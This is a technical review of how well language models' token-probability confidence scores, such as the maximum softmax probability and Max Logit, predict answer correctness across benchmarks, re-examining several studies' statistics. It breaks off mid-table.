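Santilli and colleagues use the term "mutual bias" for cases where the same property affects both the confidence score and the grade. They studied it in free-text answers, where word-overlap grading and many confidence scores both tend to favour short answers. With this grading, answer length appeared to be a competitive confidence score, but it ranked last when a language model graded the answers.

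Free-text grading also lets researchers choose a grading method that makes a confidence score look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately picked the method that most helped each score. The probability of the least likely token in the answer then ranked among the top three scores in 50% of cases, up from 12.5% under their reference grading. Checking multiple-choice letters against an answer key leaves much less room for this.

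### Significant, but in which direction?

Yi 34B's Max Logit passed the significance test on WinoGrande under both prompt wordings with an average AUROC of only 50.7%, which suggests that one wording fell well below 50%. The published numbers show how far below. If a score is useless, the standard error of its AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

Yi 34B got 67.5% of the 6,000 questions right, so $n_+$ is about 4,050 and $n_-$ about 1,950, which gives a standard error of 0.80 points. To be significant at the 0.0001 threshold, an AUROC must be at least 3.9 standard errors, or 3.1 points, from 50%. Two significant AUROCs can therefore average 50.7% only if one is at most 46.9% and the other at least 54.5%.

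The MSP results for the same model and dataset support the same conclusion. The AUROC averaged 49.2% across the two wordings, and only one wording's value differed significantly from 50%. If that value had been above 50%, it would have been at least 53.1%, and the other would have been at most 45.3% and therefore significant too. The significant value must therefore have been between 45.3% and 46.9%, which means that under that wording, Yi 34B's wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than its right ones.

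All of this is inferred from rounded averages, and the AUROCs for each wording would settle the question. The counts of significant results may also be wrong. The dataset tables list two significant Max Logit results out of two for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, although Plaut and colleagues had no logits for those models. The counts in their main table add up to 241, but the text gives 233.

If the counts are right, some results that Plaut and colleagues describe as better than chance were worse than chance. Their comparison of the two wordings wouldn't show this because it averages over five datasets, which would shrink a 7.6-point gap on WinoGrande to about 1.5 points.

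### Ties from rounding

Chat models often give their chosen letter a probability very close to 1. If the software stores it as exactly 1.0, answers that had different scores become ties. The cutoff depends on the number format:

| Format | Probabilities stored as 1.0 | Gap in logits to a single rival |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models | above 0.998 | more than 6.2 |
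| standard 16-bit | above 0.9998 | more than 8.3 |
| standard 32-bit | above 0.99999997 | more than 17.3 |

Suppose a model gives 800 right and 200 wrong answers, and rounding turns the scores of 600 right and 50 wrong answers into 1.0. These tied answers form 30,000 of the 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the right answer scored higher in 80% of the tied pairs before rounding, those pairs contributed 24,000 to the total. Each tie counts as half, so they now contribute 15,000, and the AUROC falls by 5.6 percentage points. If the order within the group was random, the AUROC doesn't change, and if it was worse than random, rounding raises the AUROC.

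Rounding can also affect the Max Logit. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so if a model's Max Logits range from 16 to 26, thousands of answers share only 81 possible values. The effect on AUROC is usually small because only answers with nearly equal scores become tied. Rounding probabilities can do more harm, since it may give most of the answers the same score.

For the MSP, the remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the other tokens and rank answers by that total, smallest first. The total equals 1 minus the MSP, and computers store numbers near zero much more precisely than numbers near one.

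### Scores that are almost always near 1

Even without rounding, scores bunched near 1 can make other tests of confidence misleading. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) mainly criticises the use of calibration as the standard test. It repeats the familiar objection that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated, and adds that a score can be calibrated on a whole benchmark but not on a particular subject within it.

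A proposed set of measures called C1 has three groups. Usefulness covers calibration and AUROC. Faithfulness requires that the confidence stay the same when a question or an answer is reworded. Structural coherence requires that the confidences follow the laws of probability, for example by adding up to 1 over all the different answers to a question.

Matta and colleagues compared three scores on 1,500 factual questions, using a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. The first was the model's stated probability that its answer was right, which had an AUROC of 55.9%. For the second, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "True" against "False", which gave an AUROC of 59.6%. They call this score "logit-based", but it is neither the MSP nor the Max Logit. The third, SliCK, is the share of 16 sampled answers that agree, and its AUROC was 82.5%.

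The first two scores were nearly always close to 1, which made them look consistent on some tests. One test compared the confidence in a two-step question with the confidence in its second step, given the correct answer to the first. Matta and colleagues argue that the confidence in the whole question shouldn't be higher. SliCK broke this rule on 31.0% of questions, but the stated probabilities broke it on only 4.9%, because scores that are always near 1 can't differ much.

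The 31.0% overstates the incoherence. A model may wrongly believe that a famous novelist wrote a book, and so be very confident about who the author's spouse was. If it is told that the real author is someone obscure, it may not know whom that person married. Its confidence then falls, which breaks the rule even though its beliefs are consistent.

Choosing a score threshold below which a model should decline to answer takes only a good ranking and some graded answers. Matta and colleagues therefore go too far when they also claim that a score must be coherent before anyone can rely on it for this decision. A score does need to be coherent to be read as a probability.

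The reported AUROC of 82.5% also warrants some caution because it pools up to 16 answers to each question, so it rests on far fewer independent observations than there are answers. In a smaller run with 200 questions and other models, SliCK's AUROC ranged from 55.8% to 73.7% across the six models for which it could be reported.

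## How well do the scores predict correctness?

Plaut and colleagues measured both scores on 15 chat models. The average AUROC of the MSP ranged from 52.5%, barely better than chance, to 84.2%. More accurate models usually had higher AUROCs, but some fairly accurate models had poor ones.

The questions came from the five multiple-choice datasets on the original leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The researchers used all of ARC-Challenge (2,590 questions) and TruthfulQA (817), and drew 6,000 questions at random from each of HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande. Every model answered all 21,407 questions under two prompt wordings, for a total of 642,210 prompts across all models. All the main results are zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no solved examples.

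The researchers picked the 13 open models by leaderboard performance and number of downloads, and added GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran the open models in 4-bit form, which saves memory by storing the weights less precisely. They cite earlier work showing that this preserves performance, but they didn't check whether it changes the confidence scores.

### Results by model

Each AUROC in the table is the unweighted average of ten AUROCs, one for each combination of five datasets and two wordings. The "Significant" columns show how many of those ten differed significantly from 50%. Accuracy and AUROC are percentages.

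| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the MSP | Significant | AUROC of the Max Logit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4 | 52.5 | 2 | 51.3 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4 | 56.9 | 6 | 55.7 | 5 |
| Falcon 40B | 43.8 | 59.3 | 7 | 54.8 | 6 |
| Yi 6B | 53.0 | 66.6 | 10 | 60.5 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3 | 64.2 | 10 | 63.5 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1 | 69.3 | 10 | 63.7 | 8 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 58.5 | 71.3 | 10 | 68.9 | 10 |
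| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 72.7 | 10 | 67.1 | 10 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1 | 59.7 | 9 | 65.5 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5 | 75.6 | 10 | not available | |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 60.2 | 9 | 61.2 | 10 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1 | 63.8 | 9 | 64.6 | 10 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4 | 81.7 | 10 | 72.6 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 83.3 | 10 | 67.4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 84.2 | 10 | not available | |

Plaut and colleagues report 233 significant results out of 280, but the table has 241. Both counts are 197 out of 200 when the Falcon and Llama 2 models are excluded, so the discrepancy must come from those four models.

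The counts of passed tests are a poor guide to how useful the scores are. SOLAR's MSP passed nine of its ten tests, but its average AUROC was only 59.7%. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, the MSP is good for three of the 15 models (Llama 3.0 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o), fair for three, poor for five and a failure for four.

### Comparing the MSP with the Max Logit

The MSP had a higher average AUROC than the Max Logit for 10 of the 13 open models. Its mean AUROC over all 13 was 66.3%, compared with 62.8% for the Max Logit.

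The gap was widest for Llama 3.1 70B, where the MSP led by 15.9 points on average and by between 11 and 22 points on every dataset. The Max Logit had its largest lead for SOLAR, at 5.8 points on average, and was ahead on all five datasets. The Max Logit's leads for Mixtral (1.0 points) and Yi 34B (0.8) and the MSP's lead for Mistral 7B (0.7) are too small to rely on without a direct test.

MSP predicts correctness unusually poorly in SOLAR, Mixtral and Yi 34B for models that get about 70% of the questions right. Their Max Logit AUROCs, between 61% and 66%, are close to the average for that score. Rounding may explain the poor MSP results, since it could create ties if many of the models' probabilities are very close to 1. This is a guess, because Plaut and colleagues don't report how many answers had identical scores, but anyone with the data could check it quickly.

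The comparison also shows that subtracting the log-sum-exp improves the ranking a lot in Llama 3.1 70B but makes it worse in SOLAR. The Llama result suggests that much of the variation in the overall level of that model's logits had little to do with correctness.

How well the Max Logit predicts correctness can also change between versions of a model. From Llama 3.0 70B to Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the AUROC of the MSP by 1.6, but the AUROC of the Max Logit fell by 5.2. Someone with a few hundred graded answers from their own model can calculate both AUROCs and pick the better score, but without graded answers, the MSP is the safer choice.

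### Changing the prompt

The two prompt wordings didn't lead to significantly different results when Plaut and colleagues averaged over the datasets. This is a fairly narrow test, because the wordings differ mainly in how they phrase the same instruction and in whether the prompt ends with "Response:" or "Answer:".

Five-shot prompting, which puts five solved examples before the question, lowered the AUROCs slightly overall. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the examples may partly disrupt the model's information about its own uncertainty, but say they don't have the evidence to conclude this.

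MSP still predicted correctness better for more accurate models with 5-shot prompting. The study gives the correlation between accuracy and AUROC as r = 0.69 in the text and 0.62 in a caption, with p below 0.005 in both places. For 15 models, a correlation of 0.69 would give p of about 0.004, and 0.62 would give about 0.014, so 0.69 is probably correct.

For the Max Logit, the correlation fell from 0.87 without examples to 0.43 with them, and was no longer significant (p = 0.14). The relationship may still exist, because with only 13 models the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.61 to 0.96 without examples and from about −0.16 to 0.79 with them.

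### Do more capable models have better scores?

In the zero-shot results, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its AUROC was 0.81 for the MSP and 0.87 for the Max Logit, both with p below 0.001. Plaut and colleagues consider this their most exciting finding. They infer that the information in the probabilities becomes more refined as chat models become more powerful, and that the pattern may extend to models that don't exist yet. (They found no such correlation for calibration error.)

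On the 13 open models, AUROC rises by about 4.7 points for the MSP and 3.5 for the Max Logit with every 10-point increase in accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC is higher for the Max Logit because its results lie closer to their trend line, but this doesn't make it the better score.

AUROC correlates less strongly with a model's size than with its accuracy. The correlation between the number of parameters and AUROC was 0.57 for the MSP (p = 0.04) and 0.36 for the Max Logit (p = 0.23). Neither meets the significance threshold of 0.006, which the researchers set to account for making eight comparisons between models. They suggest that extra parameters improve AUROC only by making the model more capable in general. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.0 8B fit this explanation well. Llama 2 70B is almost nine times larger, but the two models have nearly equal accuracy (58.1% and 58.5%) and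 similar AUROCs (69.3% and 71.3%).

The p-value makes the inference about future models look stronger than it is, because the calculation treats the 15 models as independent. Six of them are Llama models, and models from one developer are likely to share training data and methods. Averaging the results within each of the six families (Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR, Yi and OpenAI's models) still gives a correlation of 0.74 for the MSP, but with six data points the p-value is about 0.09.

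The correlation also depends on the models at the extremes. Three models have accuracies below 45% and AUROCs below 60%, and three have accuracies above 78% and AUROCs above 80%. Among the nine models in between, the correlation is −0.23. Correlations usually shrink when the range is narrow, so this doesn't refute the trend, but accuracy is little help in choosing between those nine. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR have accuracies of 67.5% and 67.1%, but the AUROCs of their MSPs are 16 points apart.

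Comparing models within a family is closer to the question of what happens when a developer builds a better model. The next table compares six models with a larger one from the same family and generation, and GPT-3.5 Turbo with the later GPT-4o:

| Change of model | Change in accuracy | Change in AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B to 40B | +14.4 | +6.8 |
| Llama 2 7B to 70B | +17.7 | +12.4 |
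| Llama 3.0 8B to 70B | +19.9 | +10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | +18.0 | +10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | +19.1 | +8.6 |
| Mistral 7B to Mixtral 8x7B | +12.7 | −4.0 |
| Yi 6B to 34B | +17.1 | −2.8 |

Accuracy rose in every pair, but the MSP became a worse predictor of mistakes in two of them. Newer versions of Llama improved on both measures over older ones of similar size. More accurate models often have an MSP that predicts mistakes better, but a developer can also raise accuracy by 17 points without improving the MSP.

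Part of the correlation probably comes from lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, so that its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$. Suppose also that its confidence score perfectly separates the questions it knows from those it guesses. The known answers outscore every wrong answer, but the lucky guesses tie with the wrong ones, so

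$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{k}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{k}{a}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2a}$$

Even with this ideal score, the AUROC is only 61% for a model with 30% accuracy, rising to 89% at 60% accuracy and 97% at 85%. Weak models therefore have low AUROCs partly because many of their correct answers are lucky guesses, which no confidence score can distinguish from wrong guesses. This effect fades as accuracy rises, so we can infer little from the large increase in AUROC between Falcon 7B and the middle of the table about how well the MSP will work in models that already answer most questions correctly. Lucky guesses also don't explain SOLAR's low AUROC, because its accuracy of 67% would allow an AUROC of about 92% under the same assumptions.

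### Small open models, with and without retrieved text

Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026), in *UQMIA*, tested different models. They gave 100 four-option questions to 20 instruction-tuned models from six families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions cover methods for measuring uncertainty in medical imaging and contain no images. The confidence score was the normalised letter probability at the first position of the reply.

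Each model answered every question twice, once with the question alone and once with five relevant passages from the researchers' own tutorial. The passages raised mean accuracy from 68.0% to 74.2% and mean AUROC from 72.5% to 78.8%, and each measure improved in 18 of the 20 models. Some of the individual results, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, question alone | AUROC, question alone | Accuracy with passages | AUROC with passages |
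|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 31 | 54.8 | 34 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38 | 59.3 | 39 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55 | 68.5 | 63 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80 | 69.9 | 84 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88 | 85.6 | 87 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93 | 66.7 | 92 | 84.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 76 | 82.8 | 83 | 73.4 |
| Falcon3 10B | 86 | 85.9 | 89 | 84.8 |

The most accurate model, Qwen2.5 14B, had one of the lower AUROCs when it saw only the question. But it made only seven mistakes, which gives its AUROC a margin of at least ±19 points by the Hanley-McNeil method. Its apparent similarity to SOLAR and its rise to 84.0% with the passages are therefore both uncertain. Even a model with 30 mistakes has a margin of about ±10 points, so the averages over 20 models are more informative than any single model's AUROC.

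Across all 20 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.71 without the passages and 0.80 with them. This supports what Plaut and colleagues found, since their study included none of these models. But the weak models again account for much of the correlation. Among the 15 models that got at least 60% of the questions right without the passages, it is only 0.29, though noise in the individual AUROCs will have lowered it.

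The passages raised both accuracy and AUROC, whereas five solved examples slightly lowered the AUROCs in the other study. This is likely because the passages contain facts relevant to the question, while the examples mostly show the format. Relevant facts could raise a model's confidence on the questions it can now answer and leave it unsure about the others. But the result needs checking on a better test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the 100 questions, and Gheiji and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may be ambiguous or biased and that independent experts should review them. The researchers also gave all 20 models the same questions and passages, so a few unusual questions could have shifted many of the AUROCs together.

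### Medical questions in Arabic and English

A larger set of questions gave lower AUROCs. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports the AUROC of the highest option probability for two models, with 95% bootstrap intervals:

| Model | English questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73.6% (71.7 to 75.4) | 64.8% (63.1 to 66.3) |
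| Jais | 61.5% (59.5 to 63.7) | 59.5% (57.7 to 61.1) |

The intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance in all four cases. The Qwen model did clearly better in English, but this may not be an effect of the language, because the Arabic and English benchmarks contain different questions. Even among the 20% of questions where Jais had its highest probabilities, 43% of its answers were wrong in English and 53% in Arabic.

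The study also tested the gap between the two highest option probabilities as a score. It was no better than the highest probability alone, with AUROCs 0.2 points lower for Qwen and about 1.5 points lower for Jais.

### Probabilities averaged over the whole reply

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covered 80 models on the difficult multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. The models wrote a short line of reasoning along with the answer. The token-based score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, not the MSP of the answer letter.

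In the Qwen3 family, the confidence scores of the two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) often predicted correctness about as well as random guessing. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did better, but the gains levelled off, and the model with 8 billion parameters was already competitive. This roughly matches the arithmetic about lucky guesses. Tao and colleagues also conclude that high accuracy doesn't imply reliable uncertainty estimates, although their example, GPT-4.1, concerns calibration.

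A score averaged over the whole reply may also depend more on the question than on whether the answer is right. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) collected several replies to each question and averaged token certainty over each full reply. In all 60 combinations of model, dataset and certainty measure, the scores were better at ranking across questions than at separating right from wrong replies to the same question, though the difference was statistically clear in only 34. A score that flags risky questions well may therefore fail to pick the right answer out of several attempts.

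### Systems that return probabilities directly

In 2026, several companies began to offer "decision models", which take a text and a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option without writing a reply. The providers don't always disclose how they produce these probabilities, so the highest one may not be a maximum softmax probability.

Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, tested five such systems on 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish specialty-training examinations, in Spanish and in English, and on 52 patient descriptions, mostly from published case reports, with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses each. They compared these systems with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and two smaller models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, which they instructed to write a probability for each option in the answer.

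None of the study's scores can therefore count as a measurement of the MSP. For GPT-6 Sol, Gemma and Qwen, the probabilities are numbers in the text of the reply. For the decision models, they are values from the provider's interface or software, and the architectures of Jev and GPT-6 Luna are undisclosed. The AUROCs, in percent with 95% bootstrap intervals, are:

| System | Source of the probability | Examination, Spanish | Examination, English | Patient cases |
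|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | returned directly | 90.4 (84.3 to 95.6) | 91.6 (85.9 to 96.4) | 73.7 (59.8 to 85.9) |
| Clef | returned directly | 85.1 (75.4 to 93.2) | 78.9 (64.1 to 91.5) | 80.0 (66.8 to 89.9) |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | returned directly | 83.1 (75.2 to 90.1) | 93.3 (89.1 to 96.6) | 81.1 (67.9 to 92.2) |
| Laya | returned directly | 61.3 (50.3 to 71.0) | 52.2 (42.5 to 62.4) | 32.3 (3.1 to 72.9) |
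| GPT-6 Luna | returned directly | too few errors | too few errors | 87.6 (77.3 to 95.9) |
| GPT-6 Sol | written in the reply | too few errors | too few errors | 87.2 (74.9 to 95.7) |
| Gemma 4 12B | written in the reply | 61.0 (49.6 to 72.2) | 58.7 (46.7 to 70.2) | 62.0 (45.8 to 78.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | written in the reply | 57.4 (48.6 to 66.0) | 60.5 (50.7 to 69.2) | 57.0 (39.2 to 74.5) |

Gemma 4 12B got 82.6% of the English questions right, but the probabilities it wrote barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. This doesn't show that its MSP would do as badly. The researchers ran Gemma and Qwen, both open models, on a laptop, so they could have obtained the probabilities of the answer letters. Comparing these with the written probabilities would have been a useful test.

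Confidence scores taken from a model's replies predict correctness better for some newer models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. The AUROC was 56.5% for Gemma 3 27B and 77.1% for Gemma 4 31B. Seven Claude models, from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.7, scored between 76.7% and 80.6%.

Decision models also differ widely in how often their high-probability answers are wrong. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 1,273 questions in the style of US medical examinations. The probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.7% for one model to 12.8% for another.

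It is hard to tell whether the trend continues in the strongest models, because they make so few errors. GPT-6 Sol disagreed with the official answer on one of the 172 rheumatology questions in each language, and GPT-6 Luna on four. Madrid-García and colleagues didn't calculate an AUROC from fewer than five errors, so neither model has one for these questions. Both models missed the same question about preventing hip fractures, whose official answer dates from 2011–2012 and may be out of date. GPT-6 Sol made 12 errors on the patient cases, which was enough to estimate an AUROC, but the interval was more than 20 points wide. A useful test of the MSP in a model this accurate would need much harder questions or many more of them, and an interface that returns token probabilities.

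## On which questions do the scores fail, and do other signals do better?

WinoGrande gave the MSP its lowest AUROC of the five datasets for every one of the 15 models that Plaut and colleagues tested. Averaging their results for the individual models gives these percentages:

| Dataset | Accuracy, 15 models | AUROC of the MSP, 15 models | AUROC of the MSP, 13 open models | AUROC of the Max Logit, 13 open models |
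|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 73.7 | 74.0 | 72.1 | 68.7 |
| MMLU | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag | 62.5 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 62.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.3 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 62.2 |
| WinoGrande | 61.4 | 59.0 | 57.3 | 55.0 |

(Plaut and colleagues' own summary has slightly lower averages, such as 57.9% for the MSP on WinoGrande. Those averages don't match the results for the individual models, and probably come from an earlier version of the study with fewer models.)

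### WinoGrande and the coin flip

In one WinoGrande sentence, Neil tells Craig that "he has to take care of the child for the day" because somebody did it last time, and the model must say whether that was Neil or Craig. The answer is Neil if "he" means Craig, and Craig if "he" means Neil. Plaut and colleagues point out that even some people would find this unclear. Their best guess is that the MSP does badly because WinoGrande's questions are designed to trick the model. But they also note that the models are about as accurate on WinoGrande as on the other datasets.

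The number of options may explain most of this. WinoGrande has two options per question where HellaSwag has four, so half of all blind guesses are right instead of a quarter. Suppose again that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, with a score that separates the two cases perfectly. With two options and an accuracy of $a$, the model knows a share $2a - 1$ of the answers, and the best possible AUROC is

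$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2a - 1}{2a} = \frac{3}{2} - \frac{1}{2a}$$

At WinoGrande's average accuracy of 61.4%, this ceiling is 69%, but with four options it would be about 90%. The difference is large despite the similar accuracies because random guessing would already score 50% on WinoGrande.

The ceiling, calculated for each model and then averaged, is 66% on WinoGrande and 87% on HellaSwag. The measured AUROCs are 59.0% and 69.1%. The MSP therefore achieves a little over half of the possible improvement over chance on both datasets, which leaves little for trick questions to explain.

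Individual models are less tidy (all figures in percent):

| Model | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Ceiling | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 | 52 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 55.8 | 60 | 56.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.8 | 68 | 61.8 |
| Yi 34B | 67.5 | 76 | 49.2 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 68.8 | 77 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.8 | 86 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 89 | 78.3 |

Plaut and colleagues take the AUROCs of Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o as a sign that sufficiently capable models can overcome the difficulty. That fits the arithmetic, since those models guess less, but Yi 34B and SOLAR are exceptions because their AUROCs are much lower than their accuracy would allow. Mistral 7B's AUROC is above its calculated ceiling, so the assumption of blind guessing must be wrong for that model, possibly because unparseable replies score zero.

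### Subjects, reasoning and entropy

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, leaves much less room for luck, because most of its roughly 12,000 questions have ten options. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, tested four models on it, using the entropy of the answer token's probabilities as the score:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out, so low entropy should go with correct answers.

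It is closely related to the MSP. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, describe both as members of the Rényi family of entropies:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $H_\alpha$ approaches the ordinary entropy above. As $\alpha$ grows, the largest probability dominates the sum, and $H_\alpha$ approaches minus the logarithm of the MSP. Unlike the MSP, the ordinary entropy depends on how the remaining probability is distributed.

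Sychev and colleagues had a much larger model, Mistral Large, label each question by whether it needs reasoning and how much. Some of the resulting AUROCs, in percent:

| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 73 | 65 | 79 | 83 |
| Psychology | 61 | 65 | 77 | 77 |
| Physics | 63 | 44 | 64 | 74 |
| Mathematics | 55 | 54 | 63 | 73 |
| Law | 50 | 57 | 58 | 69 |
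| No reasoning needed | 59 | 59 | 72 | 79 |
| Reasoning needed | 56 | 52 | 68 | 76 |
| Much reasoning needed | 53 | 53 | 61 | 73 |
| All | 58 | 52 | 70 | 77 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors on knowledge questions but not on questions that require reasoning. They cite 73% for biology and 55% for mathematics, but both figures are for Phi-4. Qwen 72B reaches 73% on mathematics, as high as Phi-4 on its best subject.

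The need for reasoning seems to have some effect, since all four models' AUROCs are 6 to 11 points lower on questions that need much reasoning than on those that need none. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this drop, because with ten options even a model with 30% accuracy could reach an AUROC of 87%. But three of the four models have a lower AUROC in law than in mathematics, and AUROCs in some other subjects aren't correspondingly higher even though Mistral Large labelled a smaller share of their questions as needing reasoning. Philosophy had the smallest share, about half, and its AUROC for Mistral Small was 49%.

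The choice of model matters more than any of this. Qwen 1.5B beat Phi-4, which has about nine times as many parameters, in every subject except philosophy.

Asking a large model to rate each question's difficulty was no substitute. Those ratings predicted errors with an AUROC of 49%.

### Mistakes with a high probability

A model can also give a wrong answer a high probability when that answer is a common false belief. If the training text repeats a myth more often than it corrects it, training rewards the model for predicting the myth. The model then picks the myth with a high MSP, so the score ranks this wrong answer among the answers most likely to be correct.

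TruthfulQA contains questions chosen to provoke such mistakes, yet the MSP does only slightly worse there than on HellaSwag. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 81.3% on TruthfulQA and 88.4% on ARC-Challenge. Confident misconceptions would have to make up only about 18% of GPT-4o's mistakes on TruthfulQA to explain this difference. This assumes that ordinary mistakes are as easy to detect on TruthfulQA as on ARC-Challenge, and that misconceptions score just like correct answers, so that the AUROC for them is 50%. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

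A preference for one option's position or letter does a different kind of damage. The sample answer that pushed Llama 2 70B towards C in *My Answer is C* caused an extreme case. Suppose a model has a milder bias that adds 1 to the logit of A on every question. In this invented example, only the four letters matter:

| | Logits without the bias | MSP without the bias | Logits with the bias | MSP with the bias |
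|---|---|---|---|---|
| No idea | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.48 |
| Some evidence for C | 0, 0, 1.2, 0 | 0.53 | 1, 0, 1.2, 0 | 0.41 |

The bias makes a blind guess look more confident and a reasonable answer look less so, which reverses their order. (The Max Logit still ranks C first, at 1.2 against 1, but only because the example keeps the overall level of the logits fixed.)

Rotating the options can remove this kind of bias. The evaluator runs the question four times, so that each option appears once under each letter, and averages the log-probabilities each option receives. The bias then affects every option equally and cancels out. This takes four runs instead of one, and it works only if the bias is the same whatever the options contain. Plaut and colleagues report no test with reordered options, so we can't tell how much of the MSP's weakness in their results comes from position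 bias.

### Several correct answers

The MSP can also be low because the model has several correct answers to choose from. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured this on 12,000 open questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. The questions share templates. For example, a question that asks for a person who won a certain award between two years has more correct answers if the years are further apart.

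Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on questions with six, but its confidence fell. Confidence measured by agreement among several sampled replies fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, and a score based on the probability of the reply fell from 77.6% to 71.0%. The agreement score fell less for the 8-billion-parameter version, by 5.6 points compared with 15.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge switches between more correct answers.

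For most of the 15 methods they tested, the AUROC also fell as they mixed questions with different numbers of correct answers. This is another form of the pooling problem. A correct answer to a question with six right answers can score lower than a wrong answer to a question with only one, even if the score separates correct from wrong answers well within each group. Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of the different answers the model samples, instead of using only the probability of the most likely one.

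The problem doesn't arise in an ordinary multiple-choice question with only one correct option. But if several options are correct and the task is to name any one of them, evaluators should expect the same problem as with open questions.

### Entropy and margin as substitutes

Replacing the MSP with entropy, or with the gap between the two most probable options (the top-two margin), costs nothing extra. Here are two questions on which the MSP is the same:

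| | Probabilities | MSP | Entropy | Top-two margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Three rivals | 0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.46 |

When two questions each have a top answer with 60% probability, entropy is lower for the one with a single rival answer, but the margin is larger for the one with three rivals, so the two measures disagree about which answer is safer. If the model is well calibrated, each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and neither measure adds anything. Entropy and margin can help only if the model is miscalibrated, and it isn't obvious in advance which one will.

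When a question has two options and their letters share all the probability, the entropy and the margin rank questions exactly as the MSP does, because the MSP determines the other letter's probability. WinoGrande questions have two options, so neither score could have improved the results there, except through the small probabilities of other tokens. In the study of medical questions in Arabic and English, which had more options, the margin was also no better than the highest probability.

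The margin also can't always be computed exactly from the log-probabilities a provider returns. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) defines it as the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the most likely other letter, which equals the difference between their logits. The provider returned only five alternatives per token, and in 261 of 12,672 samples only one of them was an option letter. This tends to happen when the model is very sure, because the other letters are then too unlikely to make the list. Filling the gap with the lowest returned value would understate the margin on those answers, so the study recorded a lower bound instead.

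### Asking the model whether it is right

Matta and colleagues took a different approach. They ran the model again and asked it whether its answer was true. Researchers call the probability that the model assigns to "True" P(True).

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared it with a score from the model's first pass, on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The first-pass score isn't the MSP of a letter. Phalod computed the log-probability of each option's text, divided it by the number of tokens, and turned the results into probabilities with a softmax over the options. The AUROCs below, in percent, are for the default wording of the true-or-false question:

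| Model and dataset | First-pass score | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
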